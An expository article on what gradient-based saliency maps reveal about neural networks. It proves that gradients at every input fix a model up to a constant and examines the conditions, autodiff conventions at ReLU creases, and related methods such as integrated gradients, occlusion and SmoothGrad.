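# What gradient-based saliency maps reveal about a neural network, and when they determine its predictions

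## Saliency maps, gradients and what it means to determine a model

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, showing how strongly a trained model's output responds to that part. For an image, the parts are pixels, and the scores are usually displayed as a second image that is brightest where the response is strongest. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to take the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to every pixel and read a large entry as a pixel where a small change would most alter the prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also applies the same calculation to the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour, and notes that it is related to adjoint sensitivity, a weather-forecasting technique that traces a forecast quantity back to the initial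 conditions.

Each saliency map is computed for one input, but people who make these maps mostly want to understand the model, including what it would do with inputs they have not tried. Whether a collection of maps can determine this is partly a mathematical question. The maps may determine it almost completely or not at all, depending on how many there are and what the reader already knows about the model.

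### Models, scores and ReLU

A model here is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one or more scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write a classifier as a function from lists of d numbers to lists of C scores, where C is the number of classes. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels is then a list of 10,000 numbers. It is simpler to follow one score at a time, such as the score for "dog", so that the output is a single number. Sarpong and Commey (2026) do the same in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of map-making methods.

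A classifier's raw score for a class is called its logit. Logits can take any value, so classifiers commonly finish with a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k, where S_k is the logit of class k. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Each probability depends on all the logits, so a saliency map made from the dog logit generally differs from one made from the dog probability.

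A neural network computes its output in a series of simple steps. A typical step multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of a ReLU network, which is a network built from this function, is piecewise linear. This means that the space of inputs splits into regions, and the output is a linear formula within each region.

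Here is a ReLU network small enough to work out by hand, with two inputs and a single ReLU:

f(x1, x2) = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) + x2

When x1 is larger than x2, the ReLU is active and the formula simplifies to 2·x1 − x2. When x1 is smaller, the ReLU gives zero and only x2 is left. So f(3, 1) = 5 and f(1, 3) = 3.

### The gradient with respect to the input

The gradient of a model at an input lists how fast the output changes as each input coordinate changes, with the weights held fixed. At (3, 1) the active formula is 2·x1 − x2, so the gradient of f is (2, −1). Raising x1 from 3 to 3.1 increases the output from 5 to 5.2, and raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 lowers it from 5 to 4.9. At (1, 3) the gradient is (0, 1).

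That zero means only that small changes in x1 have no effect near (1, 3). The model still depends on x1. If x1 moves from 1 to 4 while x2 stays at 3, the output rises from 3 to 5, because the change is big enough to switch the ReLU on.

Training a network also uses gradients, but there the software holds the data fixed and computes how a measure of the network's error would change if each weight changed. For a saliency map, the trained weights stay fixed and the input varies. The two kinds of gradient are easy to confuse, partly because the input gradient of a linear model is its weights. As Adebayo and colleagues note, the gradient of w1·x1 + w2·x2 with respect to the input is (w1, w2), and it is the same at every input. The weights of f are also fixed, but its input gradient varies because it depends on whether the ReLU is active.

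A model's gradient field over a region consists of its gradients at all the inputs there. We can picture it as an arrow at each point. The arrows for f take only two values: (2, −1) wherever x1 exceeds x2, and (0, 1) wherever x2 exceeds x1. On the diagonal, where x1 and x2 are equal, f has a crease and no gradient exists, although software still returns a value there by convention.

### The first maps for image classifiers

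Gradients were used to explain classifiers before deep networks dominated image recognition. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) took the gradient of a classifier's class probability at a single data point. The sign of each entry indicates whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size indicates by how much. They tried this on the classic iris flower measurements, with a model that separated the species *versicolor* from two others. Because the model labelled each flower according to the nearest known flowers, it had no usable gradient, so they fitted a smooth approximation to it and differentiated that. The explanation for one of the other species was that its petals were smaller than those of *versicolor*, and for the other that they were larger. The same model thus had opposite explanations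 at different inputs, and a user who had seen only the first would have been misled about the second.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers and gave the saliency map its usual form. They started from a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the entries of the gradient of the class score at that image.

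Their network had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes from 1.2 million labelled examples. To make a map, they fed in an image, picked the class with the highest score, and ran back-propagation, the layer-by-layer procedure that also computes gradients in training, back to the pixels. At each ReLU, the signal passes back only if the ReLU's input was positive. One backward pass yields the whole gradient, so the method is very fast. They then dropped the signs and, because a colour pixel has three numbers, kept the largest of the three magnitudes as that pixel's score. For the published pictures, they averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. The map of f at (3, 1), drawn by the same rule, would show 2 and 1, without the minus sign.

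Baehrens and colleagues had used probabilities, but Simonyan and colleagues used logits. They explained this choice when describing a related experiment, a search for an artificial image that scores as high as possible for a class. A search that maximizes the probability can succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image any more like the target class.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested its saliency maps by using them to locate objects. A colour-based segmentation program started from the brightest and dimmest parts of each map and outlined the object, and a box around the outline was the guess. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of test images. The winner of that year's competition failed on 29.9%, but it was trained on the locations of objects, unlike the network used for the maps. This is decent evidence that large gradients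 tend to fall on the object, even if the segmentation program accounts for some of the result. It does not show what the network would do with a different image. The many later variants, which multiply the gradient by the input, average it over several inputs, or cover up pixels instead of differentiating, also mostly score one input at a time.

### Why anyone would want a map to determine predictions

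A user who cares about one image already has the model's prediction for it, so an explanation is useful largely for what it suggests about other cases. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was accurate in the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If the model had been used to decide who gets treated first, it would have given asthmatics low priority. Someone who knew how its output changed with the asthma variable could have predicted this.

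With a small enough model, a person can work through the calculation by hand and find out what the model will do. Lipton calls this property simulatability. Deep networks lack it. Bau (2024) writes in *Salience Maps*, a set of course notes, that their computations are long and hard to follow, and that their inputs are tiny things like pixels that mean little individually. A saliency map is a substitute for following the calculation, which raises the question of how good a substitute it is.

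Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 participants. People studied images with the model's predictions and, in some groups, saliency maps. Then they predicted the model's answers on new images without maps. There were always two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. One of the models told huskies from wolves by looking at the background. After three rounds of training, people who had seen plain gradient maps predicted its answers 73.3% of the time, against 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. For a model that classified leaves, the figures were 82.4% and 78.6%. On ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had got wrong, they were 58.2% and 58.8%, so the maps made no difference. Fel (2025), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis that includes the same experiment, reports that across the rounds the gain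 from plain gradient maps was statistically significant only for the leaves.

*ALMANACS* (2023) ran the same kind of test with language models, using GPT-4 to predict the outputs of other models. None of the four kinds of explanation it tested reliably led to better predictions than no explanation.

A poor score in such a test may mean that the maps lack the information needed to predict the network, or that the reader cannot use it. The experiments cannot fully separate these causes. As an example of information a reader cannot use, Colin and colleagues remark that a complete list of a network's weights would contain everything needed to predict it but would be useless to a human being. The question of whether maps *determine* a model concerns only the information they contain, and assumes a reader who has unlimited time and makes no mistakes.

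### Determined, and among which functions

A collection of maps determines a model if only one of the functions the model might be computing fits them. Whether the maps determine the model therefore depends on which functions are possible. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this precise with a function class, which is the set of functions a model might compute, given what the user already knows about it.

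Take a model with one input, and suppose its gradient at x = 0 is 3.

- The user knows that the model has the form w·x. Then w must be 3 and the model is 3x. The map determines it.
- The user knows only that it has the form w·x + b. Then it could be 3x, or 3x + 1, or 3x − 20. The map determines it up to a constant: any two candidates differ by a number that is the same at every input. Knowing a single output is enough to find b.
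- The user knows only that it is differentiable, meaning that it has a gradient everywhere. Then 3x, sin(3x) and 3x + x² all fit. At x = 2 they give 6, about −0.28 and 10, so the map leaves the prediction wide open.

The map is the same in all three cases, but the user's prior knowledge differs. Prior knowledge can also make a map redundant. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a user who already knows that the model is linear and that every entry of its gradient equals 1 learns nothing from seeing the gradient.

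### One map, several maps, every map

The claim that saliency maps determine the model can be true or false, depending on how many maps it refers to. The running example shows the difference. Below are f and three rivals, each with its output and then its gradient at three inputs.

| Function | At (3, 1) | At (1, 3) | At (12, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 5; (2, −1) | 3; (0, 1) | 24; (2, −1) |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 5; (2, −1) | −1; (2, −1) | 24; (2, −1) |
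| f + max(0, x1 − 10) | 5; (2, −1) | 3; (0, 1) | 26; (3, −1) |
| f + 7 | 12; (2, −1) | 10; (0, 1) | 31; (2, −1) |

Suppose a user has only the saliency map at (3, 1) and the model's output there. The linear function 2·x1 − x2 matches both. If the user took this function for the model f, they would expect an output of −1 at (1, 3), but f gives 3. If f were linear, this mistake could not happen, because only one linear function has that gradient and output at (3, 1).

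A second map, made at (1, 3), rules out the linear rival, but not a rival with an extra ReLU that stays off until x1 passes 10. Another map would rule out that rival only if it were made at a point where x1 is above 10, and a rival with a higher threshold could still fit all the maps. No finite number of maps can rule out every such rival unless the user knows something else that excludes them, such as a limit on how many ReLUs the network has or on how sharply its gradient can change.

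If we had the maps at every input, an extra ReLU would show up in at least one of them. This is an idealisation, because nobody could print every map for a real image classifier, but it sets the limit on what gradients can reveal. Even then, the maps could not distinguish f from f + 7, because adding the same number to every output changes no gradient. Fel states as a theorem that two models with the same gradient at every input can differ only by such a constant.

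## Gradients known at every input fix a model up to a constant

If we know a model's gradient at every input in a region, we can find how much its output rises or falls between any two of those inputs by adding up the changes over many small steps. The gradients alone don't give us the output at the starting point. The theorem below makes this precise, and most of the difficulty is in its conditions.

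### The theorem and its proof

A region of inputs is open if every point in it has some room around it in all directions, and connected if it is in one piece. If two models, f and g, are differentiable throughout an open, connected region and have the same gradient at every point in it, then there is a constant c such that g(x) = f(x) + c for every x in the region.

To prove this, pick two inputs a and b. A chain of finitely many straight segments joins them without leaving the region. (The points that such chains can reach from a form an open set, and so do the points that they cannot reach. If there were any unreachable points, the region would be in two pieces.) Let γ(t) be the position along the chain as t runs from 0 to 1, and let γ′(t) be the velocity. By the chain rule, the output of f changes at the rate ∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t), where ∇f is the gradient and the dot means multiplying matching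 entries and adding up the results. Integrating this rate gives the total change:

f(b) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t) dt

The right-hand side depends only on the gradient and the path. Since g has the same gradient as f, g(b) − g(a) = f(b) − f(a), and so g(b) − f(b) = g(a) − f(a). This holds for every point b in the region if we keep a fixed, so the models differ by the constant c = g(a) − f(a) throughout the region.

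The formula is the fundamental theorem of calculus for line integrals, which Bau also uses to explain integrated gradients, a method for making saliency maps. A few differentiable functions have derivatives so erratic that the ordinary integral does not exist, but their gradients still determine them up to a constant. The difference g − f has zero derivative along every segment, and by the mean value theorem, a function whose derivative is zero on an interval is constant there (*Calculus, fractals, and analysis on metric spaces*, 2010).

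We can try this on the running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) + x2. Its gradient is (2, −1) where x1 is larger and (0, 1) where x2 is larger. Suppose we know these gradients and that the output at the origin is 0, and we want to find the output at (3, 1).

- Go right to (3, 0) and then up to (3, 1). On the first leg the output rises by 2 per unit for 3 units, which makes 6. On the second leg it falls by 1. The total is 6 − 1 = 5.
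- Go up to (0, 1) and then right to (3, 1). On the first leg the output rises by 1. On the second leg nothing happens until x1 reaches 1, and after that the output rises by 2 per unit for 2 units, which makes 4. The total is 1 + 4 = 5.

Both routes give the correct output, 5. For a single score, one known output determines the constant, in this case the output at the origin. A classifier with several logits has an unknown constant for each logit, and these constants can change which class it predicts.

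### Networks with creases

The theorem does not yet cover this example, because f has a crease along the diagonal and no gradient there. Every ReLU network with a crease has the same problem. The calculation still worked because each route met the diagonal at a single point, which adds nothing to an integral. A route along the diagonal would have had no gradients to add up.

We can get around this because ReLU networks are Lipschitz, meaning there is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. This holds because a weighted sum stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and a ReLU does not stretch them at all. For f, we can take L to be √5, the length of its steepest gradient.

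A Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere, meaning at all points outside a set of zero volume, or of zero area in the plane, such as the diagonal. This is Rademacher's theorem, which Kakade and Lee (2018) also rely on in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*. Along any straight line, the change in a Lipschitz function equals the integral of its rate of change, even if the rate is undefined at a set of points whose total length is zero.

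In the theorem's second version, two Lipschitz functions f and g whose gradients are equal almost everywhere in a connected open region differ by a constant there. The proof starts with two points a and b in a ball inside the region. The segment between them may run along a crease, so we shift it slightly sideways. By Fubini's theorem, which relates the volume of a set to the lengths of its slices, the points where the gradients are undefined or unequal have zero total length on almost every parallel segment. Integrating along such a segment shows that g − f is the same at both ends. Since f and g are continuous, shrinking the shift to zero shows that g − f is also the same at a and b. Overlapping balls extend the result to the rest of the region.

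### What software returns on a crease

The gradient that software returns on a crease depends on the derivative it assigns to the ReLU, max(0, z), at z = 0. PyTorch and TensorFlow set this derivative to 0. This convention can give a wrong gradient even where the function has no crease.

Kakade and Lee's example is the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, neither ReLU is differentiable. The software uses 0 as the derivative of each, so it returns 0 for the whole function. If we call this function f₂, then 10x − 9·f₂(x) also equals x, but the software gives it a derivative of 10 at zero. Using 1/2 instead of 0 would fix both cases, but no single value works for every program. For example, max(0, max(0, x)) − max(0, −x) also equals x, but its derivative comes out right only if the value is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.62.

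Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, attribute the problem to the software differentiating programs, whereas derivatives are defined for functions. They wrote a program that always outputs 0, but the software computed its derivative at zero as 1. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives a similar example in PyTorch, using two programs that each find the largest of four numbers. The difference between their outputs is always zero, but its computed derivative is nonzero at some inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different saliency maps at some inputs.

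These errors cancel when we integrate, so they don't break the theorem about maps at every input. Suppose we integrate from the origin to (1, 1) along the crease of f. If the software uses the value s for the derivative of the ReLU at zero, it returns the gradient (2s, 1 − 2s) at every point on this route. Moving one unit right and one unit up then adds 2s + (1 − 2s) = 1 for any s, which matches f(1, 1) = 1. The choice of s affects only the part of the gradient that points across the crease, which adds nothing to an integral along it.

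Bolte and Pauwels proved that this happens for any continuous function that a program computes by choosing among finitely many formulas made from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. These functions include ReLU networks and softmax. Along any straight segment, the program switches formulas only finitely often. Between switches, the software differentiates the formula in use, so integrating the gradients it returns along the segment gives exactly the change in output.

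The general theory comes from Bolte and Pauwels (2019), *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*. A conservative field gives each input a set of permitted gradient values, chosen so that the total change around any closed loop is zero whichever permitted values we use. Bolte and Pauwels show that such a field determines its function up to a constant, and that software gradients come from fields of this kind. *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one function can have many conservative fields. So two networks whose software gradients match at every input differ only by a constant, but two whose gradients differ at a few isolated inputs may still be the same function.

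In exact arithmetic, a calculation almost never lands exactly on a crease. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* that automatic differentiation software returns the true gradient at almost all inputs, for networks made from practically any operation it supports. But computers round numbers, so exact hits can happen in practice. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) trained two identical copies of a network on the same data in the same order, with the derivative of the ReLU at zero set to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The weights stayed identical until iteration 65, when the input to one ReLU was exactly zero, and then they diverged.

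Bertoin and colleagues also tested 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. With 16-bit numbers, the choice of convention changed at least one gradient for every set of weights. With 32-bit numbers, the usual default, this happened for 40% of the sets, and with 64-bit numbers it happened for none. These were gradients with respect to the weights, and a set counted as affected if the gradient changed on even one batch of images, so the chance that a given saliency map is wrong is much smaller than 40%. Still, anyone who sees an odd map in low precision can recompute it with 64-bit numbers before interpreting it.

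### What goes wrong without the conditions

If the region is in two pieces, no path within it connects them, so the constant can differ between the pieces. For example, suppose the inputs of interest have x1 either below 1 or above 2. A model could equal f where x1 is below 1 and f + 7 where x1 is above 2, and its gradients would match those of f at all these inputs.

A yes-or-no input can have this effect. In a model like the one in Lipton's pneumonia example, with asthma stored as 0 or 1, patients with asthma and patients without it form two separate groups of inputs. We could add any amount to the predicted risk of the asthmatic patients, using a term that changes only for asthma values between 0.1 and 0.9, without changing any patient's gradient, including its asthma entry. So even maps for all possible patients would not determine how the model compares the two groups, which a doctor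 would want to know. Maps at asthma values between 0 and 1, which no patient can have, would settle it.

Models whose output jumps are another exception. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether x1 is above 2, and gives a fixed output at the end of each branch. Its output is flat except where it jumps, so, as Günther and colleagues note, its gradient explanation is zero with probability 1 when we pick the input at random. A tree that switches from 0 to 100 at x1 = 2 therefore has the same blank maps as a tree that switches at x1 = 5, or as a constant model. The same is true of a neural classifier's final label if we code it as a number, which is one reason to differentiate scores instead of labels.

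Even if a model is continuous, knowing its gradient at almost every input does not determine its outputs up to a constant. The Cantor function on the interval from 0 to 1 is a counterexample. It equals 1/2 on the middle third, 1/4 on the middle third of the remaining left part, and 3/4 on the middle third of the remaining right part, and the construction continues in the same way. The flat stretches have a total length of 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, yet the function rises from 0 to 1 without a jump. Adding it to a model would leave almost every saliency map the same but change the outputs by up to 1.

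The Lipschitz condition excludes the Cantor function. After k steps of the construction, 2ᵏ intervals remain, each of length 1/3ᵏ, and the function rises by 1/2ᵏ across each. The average slope there is (3/2)ᵏ, which grows without limit, so no L is large enough. The slopes of a ReLU network with finite weights are bounded. The theorem for functions that have a gradient at every point also excludes the Cantor function, because its derivative does not exist at some of the points that the construction never removes.

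Lee and colleagues use relatives of the Cantor function to show that combining functions with rare creases can produce a function whose creases are not rare. Their two continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 each have a derivative almost everywhere, but applying one after the other gives a function that has no derivative on a set of total length 1/2. A network also applies functions one after another, so the common argument that creases in deep learning are harmless because each operation has so few is incomplete. Creases are rare in the whole network because the operations that networks really use have a stronger property. Each one divides its inputs into well-behaved pieces and follows a smooth formula on each piece, and combinations of such operations do the same.

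### Gradients known only at the data

Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most lists of 10,000 pixel values look like noise, and their saliency maps are of little interest. Suppose we know the gradients only at inputs that could occur as data. If every pair of these inputs is joined by a path of finite length that stays within the data, we can integrate the gradients along it as before. This fixes the model up to a constant on the data, but not elsewhere.

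For example, let the data be all points with x2 = 0 and x1 above 0, where the model f equals 2·x1. The rival f + 100·x2² has the same outputs and gradients on this line, because the extra term and its gradient, (0, 200·x2), are both zero when x2 is 0. At (3, 1), one unit off the line, f gives 5 and the rival gives 105. The second entry of the gradient, which we know at every data point, describes how the output changes only very close to the line. Using such maps to predict the model's outputs on unusual inputs therefore requires a further assumption about the model.

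The result fails without the requirement that the path has finite length. *On strict Whitney arcs and t-quasi self-similar arcs* (Ma, Wei and Wen, 2017) discusses a function on the plane that Hassler Whitney constructed in 1935. The function has a continuous gradient everywhere, and the gradient is zero at every point of a certain unbroken curve, yet the function is not constant on that curve.

The curve is a fractal, so jagged that its length is infinite. The Koch curve, the edge of the snowflake shape, shows how a function can change along a curve where its gradient is zero. For any k, the Koch curve consists of 4ᵏ copies of itself, each 1/3ᵏ as wide as the whole. Let a function rise steadily from 0 to 1 along the curve, so that it gains 1/4ᵏ on each copy. The gain divided by the width is (3/4)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the slope at each point is zero. An extension theorem,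 also due to Whitney, then supplies a function on the whole plane with these values and with zero gradient along the curve. Ma and colleagues credit Whyburn with showing in 1929 that this cannot happen on a set where a path of finite length within the set joins every two points.

### Maps that are not the gradients of any function

So far the maps have come from a model. If somebody instead draws an arbitrary arrow at every input, there may be no function with those gradients. For example, suppose the arrow at each input (x1, x2) is (0, x1). Going from the origin right to (1, 0) and then up to (1, 1) gives a total change of 0 + 1 = 1, but going up first and then right gives 0 + 0 = 0. No function has these gradients, because a function's change between two points can't depend on the path.

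We can test a smooth field without using paths. Taking two derivatives of a smooth function in either order gives the same result, so if v1 and v2 are the entries of a gradient, the rate at which v1 changes with x2 must equal the rate at which v2 changes with x1. In the field above, v1 = 0 does not change with x2, but v2 = x1 changes with x1 at a rate of 1, so the field is not a gradient. With more inputs, the same condition must hold for every pair of coordinates, and a grey image of 10,000 pixels has almost 50 million pairs.

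Passing this test is enough to show that a field is a gradient if the region has no holes. If the region has a hole, a field can pass without being a gradient. For example, (−x2, x1)/(x1² + x2²) passes everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined, but it adds up to 2π along a loop once around the origin, and a gradient would add up to zero. Checking that the field adds up to zero around every closed loop always works, and this is how Bolte and Pauwels define a conservative field.

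In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each region, so the derivative test always passes there and only the creases need checking. The change in the gradient across a crease must be at right angles to the crease. For f the change is (2, −1) − (0, 1) = (2, −2), which is at right angles to the diagonal. If we drop the minus signs, as Simonyan and colleagues did for their pictures, the two gradients become (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the change is (2, 0), which is not at right angles to the diagonal. Adding up the unsigned gradients along the two routes from the origin to (3, 1) now gives 6 + 1 = 7 and 1 + 4 = 5. So the unsigned maps of f are not the gradients of any function, and the theorem does not apply to them.

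### Fel's theorem on aligned predictors

Fel's thesis states the uniqueness result in terms of explanations. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each greater than 0 and at most 1, and each model outputs a single number. Let Φ(f, x) be the map that method Φ makes for model f at input x. Fel calls two models f and ψ Φ-aligned if Φ(f, x) = Φ(ψ, x) at every input x. The theorem is that if f and ψ are Φ-aligned, then there is a constant κ such that f(x) = ψ(x) + κ for every x. Fel claims this for plain saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, although the last three need separate arguments.

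To prove this for plain saliency, let x₀ be a reference input and let κ = f(x₀) − ψ(x₀). Since the models are aligned, ∇f = ∇ψ at every input. Integrating both sides from x₀ to x gives f(x) − f(x₀) = ψ(x) − ψ(x₀), so f(x) = ψ(x) + κ.

The same argument applies here because the inputs form a cube, and the straight segment between any two points of a cube stays inside it. Fel mentions a "mild assumption" but lists no conditions on the models in the theorem itself, which needs some. It is enough for the models to be differentiable everywhere, or to be Lipschitz with equal gradients almost everywhere. Without such a condition, two different decision trees are a counterexample, since their gradients agree wherever both exist. The proof also assumes that the saliency map is the gradient with its signs kept.

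Fel proved the theorem because of a training method called the neural harmonizer. It trains an image classifier both to label photographs correctly and to have gradient maps that resemble maps of the parts people considered important for recognising the object. Fel takes the theorem to suggest that learning a model's explanations means implicitly learning its decision function.

That is right for exact gradients at every input, but the harmonizer has much less information. The human maps are not accurate to the pixel, have no natural scale, and exist for only some of the training images. The method therefore rescales the maps, discards values below average, and compares blurred copies at several resolutions. The theorem does not cover such matches, and even nearly equal gradients would need a different argument. There is also no reason to expect the human maps to add up to zero around closed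 loops, and if they don't, no model could have them as its gradients.

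## Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and SmoothGrad

As the running example showed at (1, 3), a plain gradient can be zero for a coordinate that matters. This also happens where the output has levelled off. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 3 its gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) call this saturation in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. They looked for it in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, by dimming 30 photographs to black in steps. For most photographs, as brightness increased from black, the score of the top class had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness. In a picture of a camera, most pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it, yet blanking those areas raised the probability of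 "reflex camera" from 0.994 to 0.997.

Researchers have proposed many other maps to address this and other faults, such as visual noise. The four below are among the best known. Exact gradients at every input determine a model up to a constant, but it is not obvious whether these maps do too, or when two of them agree.

### The four formulas

Let x be the input, x′ the baseline (a reference input, often all zeros), and ∂ᵢf the i-th entry of the gradient of f. The methods give coordinate i these scores:

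- Gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂ᵢf(x).
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, so the integral is the average of ∂ᵢf along that line.
- Occlusion: f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ).
- SmoothGrad: the average of ∂ᵢf(x + z) over random noise z, whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

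Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a sum over steps, and the average over noise in SmoothGrad with an average over a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) found in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that integrated gradients needed about 128 steps to converge, each of which requires computing one gradient.

In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) + x2, the gradient at the input (3, 1) is (2, −1), so gradient times input gives (6, −1). Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) averages the gradient over the points (3α, α). The first coordinate is larger for 0 < α ≤ 1, so the gradient stays at (2, −1) and the map is again (6, −1). Occlusion compares f(3, 1) = 5 with f(0, 1) = 1 and f(3, 0) = 6, which gives (4, −1). In SmoothGrad with σ = 1, about 8% of the noisy inputs have x1 < x2, where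 the gradient is (0, 1), so the average gradient is about (1.84, −0.84).

| Method | Map of f at (3, 1) | Map of f at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (6, −1) | (0, 3) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (6, −1) | (0, 3) |
| Occlusion with zeros | (4, −1) | (0, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | (1.84, −0.84) | (0.16, 0.84) |

The integrated gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from applying the line-integral formula in the proof of the uniqueness theorem to the straight line from x′ to x, since each score is one coordinate's share of the integral. At (3, 1) the scores are 6 and −1, which add up to the output's rise of 5 from the baseline. The occlusion scores add up to only 3, so occlusion is not complete.

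### Gradient times input, and the trouble with zeros

Suppose two models f and ψ have the same gradient-times-input map at every input, so that xᵢ·∂ᵢf = xᵢ·∂ᵢψ for each i. If no coordinate is zero, we can divide by xᵢ to show that the gradients are equal, and the uniqueness theorem applies. Fel includes gradient times input in the theorem on aligned predictors but says only that similar reasoning covers it. The missing step is the division, which is valid because every input in Fel's domain has only positive entries.

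The score is zero wherever xᵢ is zero, whatever the model does. This is harmless if the inputs fill a connected open region and the models are Lipschitz, because the theorem needs the gradients only almost everywhere and the inputs with a zero coordinate have zero volume. It matters if a coordinate is zero at every input for which we have a map. Suppose we have maps only at inputs with x2 = 0 and x1 above 0. The running example f and the function 2·x1 + 50·x2 both have the map (2·x1, 0) at all of these inputs, although their gradients are (2, −1) and (2, 50). Similarly, if the black background of a handwritten digit is coded as 0, gradient times input is zero there for every network, including one that would react strongly to a stray mark.

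### Integrated gradients, where the total does all the work

For integrated gradients we don't need to recover the gradients at all. If f and ψ have the same maps from the same baseline, then their scores have the same total at every input. By completeness,

f(x) − f(x′) = ψ(x) − ψ(x′),

so f(x) = ψ(x) + κ, where κ = f(x′) − ψ(x′) is the same number for every x. This is Fel's argument with two repairs. The path printed in the proof, (1 − α)x₀ + α(x − x₀), ends at x − x₀ when it should end at x. And the usual baseline of all zeros lies just outside Fel's domain, so for this method we should let entries equal 0, which does no harm because we never divide by them.

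The argument uses one number per input, f(x) − f(x′), and ignores how the method divides it among the coordinates. If a method gave all of it to the top-left pixel and zero to the rest, its maps would determine the model just as well. So the fact that a method's maps determine the model is not evidence that its scores highlight the right pixels.

The total is also more robust than the split between the inputs. At (1, 1), the line from (0, 0) runs along the crease of f, so the map depends on what the software uses as the derivative of the ReLU at zero. The map is (0, 1) if that derivative is 0 and (2, −1) if it is 1, but the total is 1 in both cases.

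Completeness requires more than differentiability almost everywhere, the condition Sundararajan and colleagues state. The Cantor function meets that condition but is again a counterexample. Lipschitz models, such as ReLU networks, don't have this problem.

The baseline must also be the same for all inputs. Sarpong and Commey list a blurred copy of the image as one common choice, which changes with the image. As an extreme case, suppose the baseline for (x1, x2) is (m, m), where m is the average of x1 and x2. Then f and f + x1 + x2 have the same totals at every input, because x1 + x2 has the same value at the input as at its baseline. The individual scores differ by x1 − m and x2 − m, so in this case they contain information that the total does not.

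### Occlusion, which needs no gradients

Suppose two models f and ψ have the same occlusion maps, and let h = f − ψ. Then replacing xᵢ with x′ᵢ leaves h(x) unchanged, for every input x and every coordinate i. Two inputs that differ only in coordinate i become identical after this replacement, so h has the same value at both. Therefore h does not depend on any coordinate, which means it is constant.

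Fel reaches the same result by replacing coordinates with their baseline values one at a time until the whole input equals the baseline. This argument uses maps at partly blanked inputs, but Fel's domain excludes those inputs if the baseline is zero. The argument above requires model outputs at the blanked inputs, but not maps there.

Occlusion does not require the model to be differentiable or even continuous. Two decision trees with the same blank gradient maps can therefore have different occlusion maps. Occlusion can also compare inputs separated by a gap. In the pneumonia example, gradients could not determine how predicted risk differs between patients with and without asthma. With a baseline of 0, the occlusion score of the asthma variable is the patient's predicted risk minus the predicted risk for the same patient without asthma.

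However, we must change one coordinate at a time and have the map at every input along the way. Between two photographs with 10,000 pixels, most of these inputs would look like neither photograph. With integrated gradients, we can calculate the model's output at an input from one map and the output at the baseline, although anyone able to compute the map could simply have run the model.

### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred model

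Fel's theorem does not cover SmoothGrad, which needs a different argument. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) defines SmoothGrad as the exact average of the gradient over all possible noise. For a Lipschitz model, averaging the gradients gives the same result as averaging the outputs and then taking the gradient. So exact SmoothGrad, with its signs kept, is the plain gradient of a blurred model, whose output at x is the average of f(x + z) over the noise z. The maps at every input together determine the blurred model up to a constant. This leaves open whether two different models could have the same blurred version.

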